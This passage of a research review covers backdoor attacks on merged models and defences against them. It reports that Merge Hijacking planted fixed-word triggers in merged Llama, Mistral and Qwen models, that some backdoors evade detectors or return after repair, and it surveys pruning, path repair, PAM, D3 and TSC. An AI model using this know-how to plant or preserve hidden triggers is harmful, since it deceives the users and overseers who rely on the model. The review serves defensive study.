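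- *Fine-pruning* removes neurons that contribute little to ordinary accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues pruned the donor until its accuracy fell below 50%, attack success had dropped by no more than one percentage point. Pruning the merged model to the same level reduced attack success by about 11 points in one case and 0.7 in the other.
- *Scale-up* filters suspicious images while the model is in use. With a threshold that would also reject 10% of clean images, it missed about 44% of triggered images on average.

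### Merge Hijacking

BadMerging doesn't carry over directly to language models. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried it on Llama-3-8B in *Merge Hijacking*, and it failed both before and after merging. They developed a different attack, which they describe as the first on merged large language models.

The attacker again controls one donor and knows the public base model. They also have data for the donor's advertised task and some unrelated public datasets, but don't know the other donors, their tasks, the merging method or its settings. In the main experiments, the trigger made the merged model output a fixed word instead of answering. These experiments test whether a backdoor survives merging, but not whether it can make a model comply with dangerous requests.

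Yuan and colleagues tested the attack on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B with four merging methods: task arithmetic, DARE, DELLA and Model Breadcrumbs. DELLA is more likely to drop small weight changes than large ones, and Model Breadcrumbs also thins out task vectors before adding them. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with every model and method. For Llama, the rate was 100% with task arithmetic and between 91.8% and 96.8% with the others.

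The merged model was built to recognize paraphrases, judge whether a sentence answers a question, and detect hate speech. The trigger worked on all three tasks, although the attacker's donor model had been trained for only one. With task arithmetic, the backdoored Llama merge scored 3.4 percentage points lower than a clean merge on paraphrases and at most one point lower on the other two tasks. Someone without a clean merge for comparison could easily miss these differences.

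The attack's success depended on the merge coefficient, which sets the donor's share of the merge. Success was low when the attacker's donor had a very small share, but a share of 0.2 was enough for a high rate. Success also varied with the kind of trigger, from about 54% to 100%. Yuan and colleagues report that the attack still worked when they merged their donor with published models, including a mathematics model from NVIDIA.

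Yuan and colleagues tested three defenses, and the table gives results on the hate-speech task. CleanGen compares the merged model's likely next tokens with those of a reference model and replaces suspicious ones. They also tested it on a backdoor that reversed the model's answer instead of producing a fixed word.

| Defense | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, after |
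|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing the input | 100% | 45.0% | 84.6% | 82.8% |
| CleanGen, fixed word | 100% | 0% | 84.8% | 56.8% |
| CleanGen, reversed answer | 95.8% | 71.4% | 84.2% | 61.0% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data, then pruning | 100% | 100% | 84.6% | 85.4% |

Only the last of these failed completely. Paraphrasing sometimes removed the trigger and barely reduced accuracy, but it requires a second language model to rewrite every prompt. CleanGen stopped the fixed-word trigger entirely but left the classifier not much better than guessing. Its reference model was trained on news topics, so a better-matched one might reduce accuracy less. But someone who had a well-matched model for every task would have less reason to merge.

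### Why the merged model needs its own tests

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have found that models that pass safety checks individually can produce an unsafe model when merged. Chen and colleagues recommend auditing models both before and after merging. These audits can also catch an accidental loss of refusals.

A detector that fails on a donor can work on the merged model. Chen and colleagues tested BEAT, which checks whether adding a suspicious prompt to a known harmful request changes the model's response. They measured its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen triggered prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, which would be 50% for random guessing. BEAT scored between 50.2% and 57.4% on the attacker's donors, which were built from Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, and between 94.4% and 100% on the merged models.

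This test included prompts with the real trigger, which someone checking a merge before release usually wouldn't have. BEAT is therefore more useful for monitoring prompts once the model is in use. Even then, false alarms could be a problem if triggers are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger, a detector that caught 95% of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones would raise roughly 500 false alarms for each triggered prompt it caught.

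Testing the merged model can also miss a backdoor. Neural Cleanse and MM-BD detected no backdoors in complete merged models attacked with BadMerging. Whoever merges the models can still repeat the accuracy and refusal tests, compare the results with those of the donors and the base model, and run more than one kind of backdoor detector. A clean result lowers the risk from the triggers and attacks those tests cover.

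### Screening donors and tracing where they came from

Screening donors is still worthwhile because it catches openly unsafe ones. Testing a refusal-removed model with harmful requests usually reveals the problem, as it did for most of the donors in SkillSafe-Bench. Chen and colleagues note that platforms such as Hugging Face are increasingly inspecting models before release. But Neural Cleanse and MM-BD failed to flag the BadMerging donors, so passing a scan is weak evidence that a donor has no backdoor.

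Chen and colleagues also suggest using models from trusted sources, such as the official repositories of large technology companies. That limits who could have planted a backdoor, but it also rules out many of the specialist models people want to merge. An account's history may not help much in judging those models. In the 10a Labs survey, 61% of the accounts that made refusal-removed models had published only one.

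Lineage records could show whether donors share an ancestor, and so possibly a backdoor that averaging wouldn't dilute. They could also identify which merges to withdraw or retest if someone later found a backdoor in a donor. But the records on public platforms are incomplete. 10a Labs couldn't determine the original base model for 777 of its 12,360 repositories, mostly compressed copies of models with custom names.

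When records are missing, researchers can try to infer a model's ancestry from its weights. Casper and colleagues explain that existing methods mainly handle models with a single parent, so they don't yet deal with merges. Measuring how much each parent contributed is also an unsolved problem. Mapping a whole platform would take millions of comparisons between models, and an uploader might disguise where a model came from.

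A watermark, an identifying mark that a developer builds into a model, could make tracing easier. But Casper and colleagues cite evidence that watermarks in a model's outputs can become undetectable after merging, compression or further fine-tuning. Because BadMerging backdoors persist through merging, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a developer could add a harmless one to a model and later check whether a merge responds to it. This would help the developer identify a merge that used the model, but not determine whether the other donors were safe.

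Cryptographic proof of training is a more ambitious option. It would let a developer prove that a model was trained in a particular way, for example without certain data, while keeping the training data private. Producing such proofs for large language models currently takes far too much computation to be practical.

Casper and colleagues examined documentation for ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and several image and video generators. They found no mention of methods for tracing models after release, although some developers may use such methods without reporting them.

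### Masking suspicious weights

A merger who can't tell which donor is unsafe can try to remove backdoors while merging. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, propose Defense-Aware Merging (DAM), which uses two masks to select weights:

1. For each task, the method creates a small change to the images that imitates the effect of a trigger.
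2. One mask marks weights that several tasks share, where the tasks may interfere with one another. The other marks weights that are especially sensitive to the imitation trigger.
3. The method adjusts the masks in turn, using unlabeled images, to keep the model's predictions confident on both the original and the altered images.
4. It resets the marked weights to their values in the base model.

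Resetting a weight also removes any useful learning stored there, so the masks have to balance safety against accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested the method on six CLIP classifiers, two of them backdoored. Fisher merging, one of the ordinary methods in the table, counts each model's most important parameters more heavily. The Concrete method masks shared weights but doesn't look for backdoors.

| Method | Accuracy, all six tasks | Attack success, two backdoored tasks | Attack success, all six tasks |
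|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clean models | 91.2% | 33.2% | 24.8% |
| Plain averaging | 71.5% | 93.1% | 53.8% |
| TIES | 74.6% | 99.4% | 47.4% |
| Fisher merging | 76.3% | 59.6% | 38.9% |
| Concrete | 85.9% | 70.8% | 37.7% |
| DAM | 85.2% | 64.5% | 35.8% |

DAM improved modestly on Concrete, the most accurate of the ordinary methods. Fisher merging had a lower attack success rate on the two backdoored tasks but was nearly nine points less accurate overall.

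The 64.5% average comes from two very different results. DAM reduced attack success to 43.4% for aerial photographs, close to the clean model's 42.1%. For satellite images, the rate was still 85.6%, compared with 24.4% for the clean model.

Yang and colleagues also found that a backdoor could spread to tasks whose donor models were clean. Before merging, a clean classifier for street numbers gave the attacker's label for 36.2% of triggered images. The rate rose to about 73% after plain averaging with the other five models, and to 47.1% with DAM. Testing the merged model only on a suspicious donor's task could therefore miss some of the damage.

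Adding clean models to the merge lowered attack success more than masking alone. When Yang and colleagues included a clean model for each of the two backdoored tasks, the average attack success rate with DAM fell from 35.8% to 24.5%, about the same as for separate clean models. Plain averaging with the same extra models gave 29.5%.

### Adding a protective model after merging

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, repair the merged model after the fact. Their method, LFPM, trains a protective model from the same base and blends it in:

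θ_repaired = θ_base + (1 − α)τ_merged + ατ_protective

Here τ_merged is the merged model's total change from the base, and α is between 0 and 1. LFPM first searches for disturbances that strongly affect the merged model's internal features but leave an image's main content intact, and uses them in place of the unknown trigger. It then trains the protective model to answer correctly despite these disturbances, both on its own and when blended with the merged model. The defender needs a set of images (10,000 from ImageNet in the experiments) but doesn't need to know which donor is unsafe.

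The table gives results for six-task CLIP merges. The adaptive attack was designed with knowledge of LFPM. Pawlak and colleagues proposed white-square subtraction as a defense. PAM is a training method that makes a model less sensitive to small weight changes.

| Defense | BadMerging success | Accuracy | Adaptive attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 63.6% | 100.0% | 62.7% |
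| White-square subtraction | 64.2% | 42.9% | 80.1% | 44.0% |
| PAM | 4.4% | 46.7% | 18.1% | 49.1% |
| LFPM | 0.5% | 58.7% | 2.4% | 57.1% |

LFPM nearly eliminated both attacks but lowered accuracy by about five points on average. Most of the loss against BadMerging came from two tasks. Accuracy fell from 62.2% to 45.7% on satellite images and from 43.1% to 33.3% on traffic signs, but barely changed on everyday objects and pets. ImageNet consists mostly of ordinary photographs, so the protective model may have learned too little about specialized images. A defender with suitable images might lose less accuracy, though Zhu and colleagues would need to test that.

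White-square subtraction reduced accuracy far more here than in Pawlak and colleagues' experiments. Their merges combined models for a single task, and their subtraction may also have been weaker. LFPM's advantage was smaller against LoBAM, an attack on models fine-tuned with LoRA. LFPM lowered the attack's success rate from 86.1% to 3.8%, while PAM lowered it to 3.1% with about two points less accuracy.

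Both DAM and LFPM have been tested only on image classifiers. These results don't show whether either method would remove a backdoor from a merged language model, where the attacker can choose any text as the trigger and any response as the target.

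## Repairing a backdoored network along a low-loss path

Averaging doesn't weaken a backdoor that all the models share. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows how to get a mostly clean network from two networks with the same backdoor. The defender uses a small set of clean examples to train a low-loss path between them, then picks a network partway along it. Later papers call this mode connectivity repair. Unlike most merging, it requires some training, but the repaired network is still a weighted sum of full sets of weights.

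The original experiments used small image classifiers with 16 or 26 layers and two datasets, CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of objects and animals, and SVHN, which has photographs of house numbers. To create the backdoor, Zhao and colleagues put a white block in the bottom-right corner of 10% of the training images and relabeled those images as the attacker's class. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the two backdoored networks had clean accuracies of 85% and 87%, and the trigger worked at least 98% of the time in both.

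### Training the curve

The path is a quadratic Bézier curve:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two networks, and t is the position along the curve, from 0 to 1. Another full set of weights, θ, determines how the curve bends. The formula gives w₁ at t = 0 and w₂ at t = 1. At t = 0.1, the coefficients of w₁, θ and w₂ are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01.

For example, suppose w₁ is (2, 0), w₂ is (0, 2) and θ is (3, 3). The curve bends toward θ without reaching it, passing through (2, 2) at the halfway point, where a straight line would pass through (1, 1).

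Training keeps both endpoints fixed and looks for the θ that minimizes the average loss along the curve:

L(θ) = E[ℓ(φ(t))], with t drawn from U(0, 1)

The loss on clean examples is ℓ, U(0, 1) means that every t between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and E is the average over those values. Nobody can measure the loss at every point, so training uses random samples, as Garipov and colleagues did. Each step has three parts:

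1. Draw a random t.
2. Compute the network φ(t) and its loss on a batch of clean examples.
3. Adjust θ slightly to lower that loss.

This training uses no triggered images, so it neither rewards the network for keeping the backdoor nor directly penalizes it for doing so.

Dilution alone can't explain why the repair works, so the trained θ must also counteract or disrupt the backdoor. At t = 0.1, the network keeps 81% of w₁. In the earlier film-review example, scaling the backdoor by 0.81 would reduce the trigger's effect only from 8 to about 6.5, and the attack would still succeed.

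### Results by amount of clean data

The table compares path repair with fine-tuning on the same clean images. The path results are from t = 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and t = 0.2 for SVHN.

| Dataset and clean images | Accuracy, path | Accuracy, fine-tuning | Attack success, path | Attack success, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2,500 | 88% | 84% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 83% | 82% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
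| CIFAR-10, 500 | 80% | 78% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 77% | 74% | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 63% | 46% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| SVHN, 2,500 | 96% | 96% | 2.5% | 14% |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 94% | 94% | 3% | 7% |
| SVHN, 500 | 93% | 91% | 3.6% | 29% |
| SVHN, 250 | 89% | 89% | 4.3% | 63% |
| SVHN, 50 | 82% | 76% | 16% | 60% |

On CIFAR-10, path repair and fine-tuning removed the backdoor about equally well, but path repair was more accurate, by four points with 2,500 images and by 17 points with 50. Its 63% accuracy with 50 images was still far below that of the original networks. On SVHN, path repair was better at removing the backdoor. With 250 images, the two methods were equally accurate, but the trigger still worked 63% of the time after fine-tuning.

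Zhao and colleagues also swapped the two architectures between the datasets. Path repair again removed more of the backdoor, but the repaired network was sometimes less accurate. With 250 CIFAR-10 images, for instance, it had 77% accuracy and a 2.3% attack success rate, compared with 83% and 20% for fine-tuning. Better removal was the more consistent advantage, appearing in three of the four combinations of architecture and dataset.

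The other baselines did worse. Pruning the first CIFAR-10 network and retraining it on 50 images kept accuracy at 81%, but the trigger still worked 82% of the time. A new network trained on 2,500 images reached only 50% accuracy.

The results of fine-tuning also depend heavily on its settings. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a low learning rate gave a more accurate network than path repair but left attack success at about 40%. A higher rate removed the backdoor faster but reduced accuracy more. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't easily tell which setting to use.

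### Choosing a point on the curve

Path repair has a similar problem, because the defender has to choose the position t on the path without knowing the attack's success rate. Networks close to the endpoints may keep the backdoor, while those near the middle are usually the least accurate. The best position also varies, and the networks reported for the four combinations of dataset and architecture were at t = 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7.

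Zhao and colleagues suggest using clean accuracy to choose a network along the path. A defender with a large clean test set would pick a network about six percentage points less accurate than the endpoint. A defender with only the small clean set would accept a drop of ten points, estimating accuracy by cross-validation. This means repeatedly training the curve on four-fifths of the images and testing it on the rest. If the endpoint's accuracy were 87%, these rules would give networks with accuracies of about 81% and 77%, so a defender who followed them could end up with a less accurate network than the best ones in the table.

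### Starting from one backdoored network

A defender often has only one suspect network. In that case, Zhao and colleagues propose fine-tuning it on clean data and using the result as the second endpoint. They fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on 2,000 images, then trained the curve with different amounts of data. On the curve trained with 250 images, the trigger failed every time at t = 0.25.

This example is weak evidence for the single-network version. The fine-tuned endpoint already resisted the trigger and was more accurate than the network at t = 0.25, so the defender would have done better to stop after fine-tuning.

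### Repairing injected errors

Zhao and colleagues also tested error injection, in which an attacker changes a trained network's weights directly to make it misclassify a few chosen images. They made two CIFAR-10 networks misclassify the same four images while trying to preserve the labels of 996 others. This lowered accuracy on other images from 88% to 78% in one network and from 86% to 75% in the other.

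Path repair corrected all four errors with every amount of clean data. For these two networks, its accuracy was 92% with 2,500 images and 88% with 50. Fine-tuning also corrected all the errors, but its accuracy was lower, at 88% and 82%. In the other three combinations of dataset and architecture, fine-tuning sometimes left one error in place. With only four targeted images, one remaining error means an attack success rate of 25%, so these rates are much coarser than those for backdoors.

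### Why the path might avoid the backdoor

Zhao and colleagues support their explanation with two analyses. They first added random noise to a backdoored network 1,000 times to check whether any large change to the weights would remove the backdoor. The noisy networks generally had low accuracy and high attack success. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, noise left one network with an accuracy of 21% and an attack success rate of 97%. A good repair is therefore unlikely to happen by chance.

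However, the noise was very large. Its standard deviation for each weight was the difference between the two endpoints, so a noisy network was typically about as far from its starting point as the other endpoint was. A network at t = 0.1 may have moved much less. Noise matched to that smaller distance would better test whether the direction of the change matters.

In the other analysis, Zhao and colleagues compared input gradients, which measure how the loss changes when each pixel changes slightly. If two networks have similar losses and input gradients at an image, they should respond similarly to small changes in it. For each image, they calculated the cosine similarity s between the gradients of a network on the path and those of an endpoint, and converted it to a distance, |s − 1|/2.

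The gradients stayed more similar to the endpoints' on clean images than on triggered ones. This fits the idea that clean training preserves the network's ordinary behavior and lets its response to the trigger change. But it mostly describes a successful repair, and doesn't explain why the response to the trigger changes enough to stop the attack or predict when the repair will fail.

### An attacker who knows the defense

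An attacker who expects path repair could try to backdoor the whole path in advance. Zhao and colleagues simulated this by training a curve on poisoned data, adjusting its endpoints as well as θ, until the trigger worked more than 95% of the time along the whole curve. The attacker then released only the endpoints, and the defender trained a new curve between them on clean images that the attacker couldn't alter.

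The defense still worked, but on a smaller part of the curve. Most networks between t = 0.25 and t = 0.75 resisted the trigger, whereas the range in the ordinary attack was t = 0.1 to t = 0.9. A defender who reused t = 0.1 might therefore have failed to remove the backdoor.

At t = 0.27, path repair with 2,500 images gave 90% accuracy and a 3.8% attack success rate. Fine-tuning did almost as well, at 88% and 4.1%. With 50 images, path repair gave 75% and 5.6%, and fine-tuning gave 69% and 5.9%. This attack was designed to defeat path repair, but both defenses worked against it, so the test gives little evidence of which is harder to evade.

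An attacker could also release two nearly identical networks, which would give the defender little more than one network to work with. Zhao and colleagues recommend the single-network version in that case.

### A path can lose robustness too

Clean training can also fail to preserve behavior that the defender wants. An adversarial example is an image with small changes chosen to make a network misclassify it. The attacker needs neither a trigger nor access to the training data. Adversarial training makes a network more robust by training it on such images with their correct labels.

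Zhao and colleagues used the full set of clean images to train paths between pairs of ordinary networks, pairs of adversarially trained networks, and mixed pairs. They then attacked nine networks on each path. The ordinary loss had no barrier on any path, but the loss on adversarial examples did, most clearly when at least one endpoint was adversarially trained. Networks between two robust endpoints were less robust than either endpoint, although their ordinary losses were similar.

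The loss on adversarial examples closely followed the curvature of the ordinary loss with respect to the pixels. Where this curvature is greater, a small change to an image can raise the loss more. Ordinary training doesn't control it, so the loss on clean images can stay flat along a path while the networks on that path become easier to attack.

Training the path on adversarial examples removed the barrier between two networks of the same kind, but not between an ordinary network and a robust one. *Deep Model Fusion*, a 2023 survey, describes a later method that uses adversarial training to find paths that resist several types of attack.

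 Ordinary paths, according to *Deep Model Fusion*, aren't robust enough to handle such a variety.

### Later comparisons

Path repair did less well in later tests, which included more kinds of trigger. *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) compared it with the paper's own method, NAD. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on clean data, then uses the copy as a teacher. NAD trains the original network to classify clean images correctly while concentrating its activity on the same parts of each image as the teacher does.

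They gave every method 5% of the clean training data. The table shows attack success rates for a small classifier.

| Trigger | No repair | Fine-tuning | Path repair | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch | 100.0% | 17.2% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Patch computed from the network | 100.0% | 71.8% | 41.3% | 19.6% |
| Random noise over the whole image | 100.0% | 36.6% | 64.3% | 4.0% |
| Patch on correctly labeled images | 99.2% | 75.1% | 33.0% | 9.2% |
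| Wave pattern | 99.9% | 9.2% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Reflection | 95.2% | 14.4% | 8.8% | 3.2% |
| Average | 99.0% | 37.4% | 25.6% | 7.2% |

Path repair was slightly better than NAD against two triggers and much worse against three. Its average clean accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 80.8% for NAD. It was also slower, since Li and colleagues trained the path for 100 passes through the clean data, while NAD took ten after preparing the teacher. With 20% of the clean data, both methods stopped nearly all the attacks.

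The comparison isn't entirely fair to path repair, because both endpoints were the same backdoored network. With w₁ = w₂ = w, the formula at t = 0.3 becomes 0.58w + 0.42θ, which is a point on the straight line from w to θ. When Li and colleagues used a fine-tuned second endpoint instead, the average attack success rate rose to 31.8%. They didn't test two separately trained networks, which Zhao and colleagues used in their main experiments. They also chose NAD's main setting separately for each attack, which a defender facing an unknown trigger couldn't do directly.

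*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) also compares path repair with fine-tuning, using six attacks and 500 clean CIFAR-10 images. Path repair cut average attack success from 97.6% to 16.3% and lowered accuracy by 7.7 points. Fine-tuning did better on both measures at both learning rates. The higher rate cut attack success to 3.0% and lowered accuracy by 7.0 points, while the lower rate cut attack success to 12.4% and lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. Path repair also took about three times as long, at 286 seconds compared with 94. Path repair's advantage over fine-tuning in the 2020 experiments therefore doesn't hold in general.

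The single-network version did worst in a more recent test. In *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) repaired networks using 5% of the clean data, across 16 combinations of attack and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10. The repair reduced attack success below 15% in only one combination, a simple patch added to 5% of the training images. When the patch was in 1% of the images, attack success after repair was 18.1%. Most of the other attacks remained nearly as successful as before. For example, a trigger blended across the whole image still worked 99.0% of the time.

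Peng and colleagues attribute these failures to the fine-tuned endpoint staying in the same low-loss region as the backdoored network. The curve between them can then have low loss on triggered images as well as clean ones. Their method reorders the hidden units of a copy to move it to a different region before training the curve, and it did much better. But their explanation is incomplete, because path repair weakened several attacks in the NAD experiments even with identical endpoints.

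All these tests measured attack success soon after the repair, and a backdoor that seems to be gone can return with further training.

### Language models

No one appears to have published a test of path repair on a text-only language model. The closest is a test by Peng and colleagues on CLIP's image encoder. They used the version of path repair with a fine-tuned endpoint, and the trigger still worked 96.6% to 99.9% of the time.

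Researchers have studied low-loss paths in language models for purposes other than removing backdoors. *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) looks for paths between copies of a model trained with different data or settings, and measures how well the networks along them perform their tasks. Researchers have used other methods to remove backdoors from language models. *Fine-mixing* mixes in clean pre-trained weights and checks for backdoors in the embeddings, the numbers that represent each word, but it doesn't train a curve. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) tests removal methods, including ordinary fine-tuning and suppressing parts of the network that differ between clean and backdoored versions, on Gemma and Qwen models with about four billion parameters.

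Path repair could be harder to use on language models. Training the curve involves three full sets of weights, which takes substantial computing resources for a model with billions of parameters. Public language models are also often fine-tuned from the same base, so two suspect models may lie in the same low-loss region, where the method did badly in Peng and colleagues' tests. Separately trained endpoints would avoid that problem, but *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) describes paths between such networks as difficult to find and notes that there have been few attempts. A path trained only on ordinary text might also lose some of the model's refusals, as paths between robust image classifiers lost robustness.

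## Why a backdoor can return after repair

A low attack success rate after a repair means the original trigger no longer works. But the network may still contain most of what the backdoor depended on, in which case a little more training or a slightly different trigger can bring it back. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers.

### Relearning from a few poisoned images

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested how easily repaired networks relearn a backdoor. They planted four kinds of backdoor in CIFAR-10 classifiers, repaired them, and trained each repaired network for five more passes through 1,000 images, of which one to ten carried the trigger and the attacker's label. An attacker could do the same by slipping a few such images into the data that someone later uses to fine-tune the repaired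 network.

They compared five repairs. ANP prunes suspicious neurons, while I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST are modified forms of fine-tuning. BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger and trains the network to ignore it. They also tested a clean network and an idealized repair called exact purification, which fine-tunes on images that contain the real trigger but have correct labels. The table gives averages over the four backdoors.

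| Network | Clean accuracy after repair | Attack success after repair | Attack success after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 93.7% | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU | 93.1% | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM | 93.1% | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| FST | 94.0% | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| BTI-DBF | 92.6% | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Exact purification | 93.5% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Never backdoored | 95.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

The clean network is the control. Its attack success barely rose, so the poisoned images were too few to teach the backdoor from scratch, and the five repaired networks must have retained part of it. Min and colleagues chose the number of poisoned images with this in mind, because ten images with the patch trigger would have taught even a clean network much of the backdoor.

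An attacker who can't retrain the network may still be able to revive the backdoor by adjusting the triggered images. Min and colleagues found such adjustments by querying the repaired networks, and the adjusted images raised attack success by 66 percentage points on average. The first version of their attack also fooled clean networks, so they added a penalty to discourage that.

This problem makes other reactivation results harder to interpret. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, measured how similarly a repaired network and its backdoored original respond internally to triggered images, on a scale where a clean network scores 0 and the original scores 1. Many repaired networks scored high even when the trigger rarely worked. An attacker with full access to the weights could make small changes to the trigger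 so that it worked on 93.9% of images in repaired CIFAR-10 networks. But the same method worked on 85.0% of images in clean networks, so most of that success doesn't require a leftover backdoor. The gap was wider on Tiny ImageNet, at 71.0% for repaired networks and 39.8% for clean ones.

### Mixing the repaired network with the backdoored one

To find out why exact purification lasted, Min and colleagues interpolated between each backdoored network and its repaired version:

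θ(t) = (1 − t)θ_backdoored + tθ_repaired

They measured attack success along this line. With the ordinary repairs, it passed 20% once the backdoored network supplied more than about half of the weights. With exact purification, it was still 2% or less at that point and stayed low until the backdoored network's share passed 80%.

Exact purification therefore moved the network further from the backdoor along this line, although all the repairs had similar attack success rates at t = 1. Clean accuracy would not have shown the difference, because error on clean images hardly changed along any of the lines.

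Interpolation needs no training, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger would have to reconstruct it to measure attack success, and the reconstruction may miss part of the backdoor.

### Moving further from the backdoored network

Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), the remedy that Min and colleagues propose, tries to push the repaired network further along the line. Each training step has three parts:

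1. Move temporarily from the current weights a distance ρ back toward the backdoored network.
2. At that point, compute the change that would improve performance on clean images and on images with a reconstructed trigger, all correctly labeled.
3. Apply that change to the current weights, not to the temporary ones.

For example, if the backdoored weights are (0, 0) and the current weights are (3, 4), the distance between them is 5. With ρ = 0.5, the temporary point is (2.7, 3.6), which is 0.5 closer to the backdoored weights. The backdoor is stronger there, so training continues to correct it after the backdoor has stopped working at the current weights.

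In the same CIFAR-10 experiment, the attack success rate with PAM was 2.2% after repair and 4.6% after relearning, with 92.7% clean accuracy. PAM uses the triggers that BTI-DBF reconstructs, but with BTI-DBF alone the attack success rate rose to 92.1% after relearning. Adding a method that makes the network less sensitive to weight changes in general to BTI-DBF didn't help, so the direction of the temporary step seems to matter.

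The step size, ρ, also affects whether the backdoor returns. For a trigger blended across the whole image, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 reduced attack success after relearning from 33.3% to 0.3%, but it also lowered clean accuracy after repair from 94.0% to 92.0%. Min and colleagues used different values of ρ for different attacks and suggest that a defender raise ρ until clean accuracy approaches a chosen minimum.

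*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested PAM against ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and found it much less effective than the original paper had. Attack success averaged 12.9% after repair and 45.2% after relearning, compared with 0.4% and 10.0% for an idealized repair using the real triggers. The paper attributes the failures to poorly reconstructed triggers, especially when a trigger resembles ordinary image features. That can't be the whole explanation, because the backdoor also returned when the trigger was a simple patch, with 58.1% attack success compared with 3.9% in the original paper. With the new paper's own method, which trains on images altered to imitate the backdoor, attack success averaged 12.5% after relearning.

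Even with the idealized repair, the attack success rate was 70.8% after the model relearned a reflection trigger. Some triggers may be easy to learn, so a high rate after relearning doesn't always mean the repair was poor.

### Extending the fine-tuning line

Ordinary fine-tuning often fails before any relearning. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, fine-tuned backdoored networks on all the available clean training images, so a shortage of data couldn't explain a failure. They then followed the line from the backdoored network through the fine-tuned one and out the other side:

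θ(t) = θ_backdoored + t(θ_fine-tuned − θ_backdoored), with t from 0 to 2

This is the merging formula, with the backdoored network as the base model and t as the merge coefficient. At t = 1, which is the fine-tuned network, the backdoor still worked well for three of the four attacks. When t was slightly above 1, attack success fell substantially while clean performance hardly changed. Fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction, but not far enough to leave the region where the backdoor works.

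Their explanation assumes that the backdoored network is at a minimum of the backdoor loss, which is low when triggered images get the attacker's label. Near a minimum, the loss rises roughly with the square of the distance, so going from t = 1 to t = 1.5 multiplies the rise by 2.25. But the network was also trained on clean images, so the same reasoning could predict a rise in clean loss, and it doesn't explain why clean performance survives.

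Their repair, D3, looks for the most distant network that still performs well on clean data:

maximize distance(θ, θ_backdoored), subject to clean loss ≤ ε

In practice, D3 measures distance only in the final linear layers, to limit overfitting. It also keeps the overall size of those layers' weights fixed, because scaling them up would increase the distance while barely affecting the predicted labels.

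With 5% of the clean CIFAR-10 data, fine-tuning left a blended trigger working 96.1% of the time, while D3 cut the rate to 0.2%. Clean accuracy was 92.8% with fine-tuning and 92.3% with D3. D3 also resisted an attacker who had widened the region where the backdoor works. In the hardest version of that test, the blended trigger worked 82.2% of the time after fine-tuning and 2.7% after D3.

These tests measured attack success right after the repair. FST also concentrates on the final layer, which it reinitializes. In experiments by Min and colleagues, backdoors returned quickly in models repaired with FST. D3 could have the same weakness if the earlier layers still recognize the trigger, so it needs a relearning test.

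### Using weight symmetry to leave the backdoor region

Peng and colleagues reorder the hidden units in a copy of the backdoored network to get a path endpoint outside the original network's low-loss region. The reordering doesn't change the function the copy computes.

For example, suppose a network has one input and two hidden units that pass on positive values unchanged. Their incoming weights are 3 and 1, and their outgoing weights are 1 and 2, so an input of 1 gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. Swapping the units gives incoming weights of 1 and 3 and outgoing weights of 2 and 1, which doesn't change the output for any input. But averaging the original and swapped weights gives both units an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 1.5, so an input of 1 now gives 2 × 1.5 + 2 × 1.5 = 6.

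The method, Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC), uses this as follows:

1. *Weaken the backdoor.* Reorder the copy so that its units match the original's as poorly as possible on clean data. Train a curve between the two networks on clean data, and take the network at t = 0.4. Both endpoints contain the full backdoor, but the middle of the curve can pass outside the region where it works. Clean accuracy also falls there.
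2. *Recover accuracy.* Reorder the units of that intermediate network to match the original as closely as possible. Train a second curve from the original to the realigned network, and again take the point at t = 0.4.

One round wasn't enough to remove the backdoor, so Peng and colleagues lightly fine-tune the resulting network and start the next round from it. They recommend three rounds for ordinary classifiers, which take 1,200 passes through the clean data at 200 passes per curve.

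Their theory shows that a worse match between the endpoints raises an upper bound on the loss along the curve, but it doesn't prove that the loss on triggered images rises. The bound for clean images rises as well, which is why the method needs its second stage.

The table compares TSC with other repairs, averaging over 16 combinations of attack and poisoning rate on each dataset. All the repairs had access to 5% of the clean training data. SAU fine-tunes a network to resist adversarial changes to its inputs.

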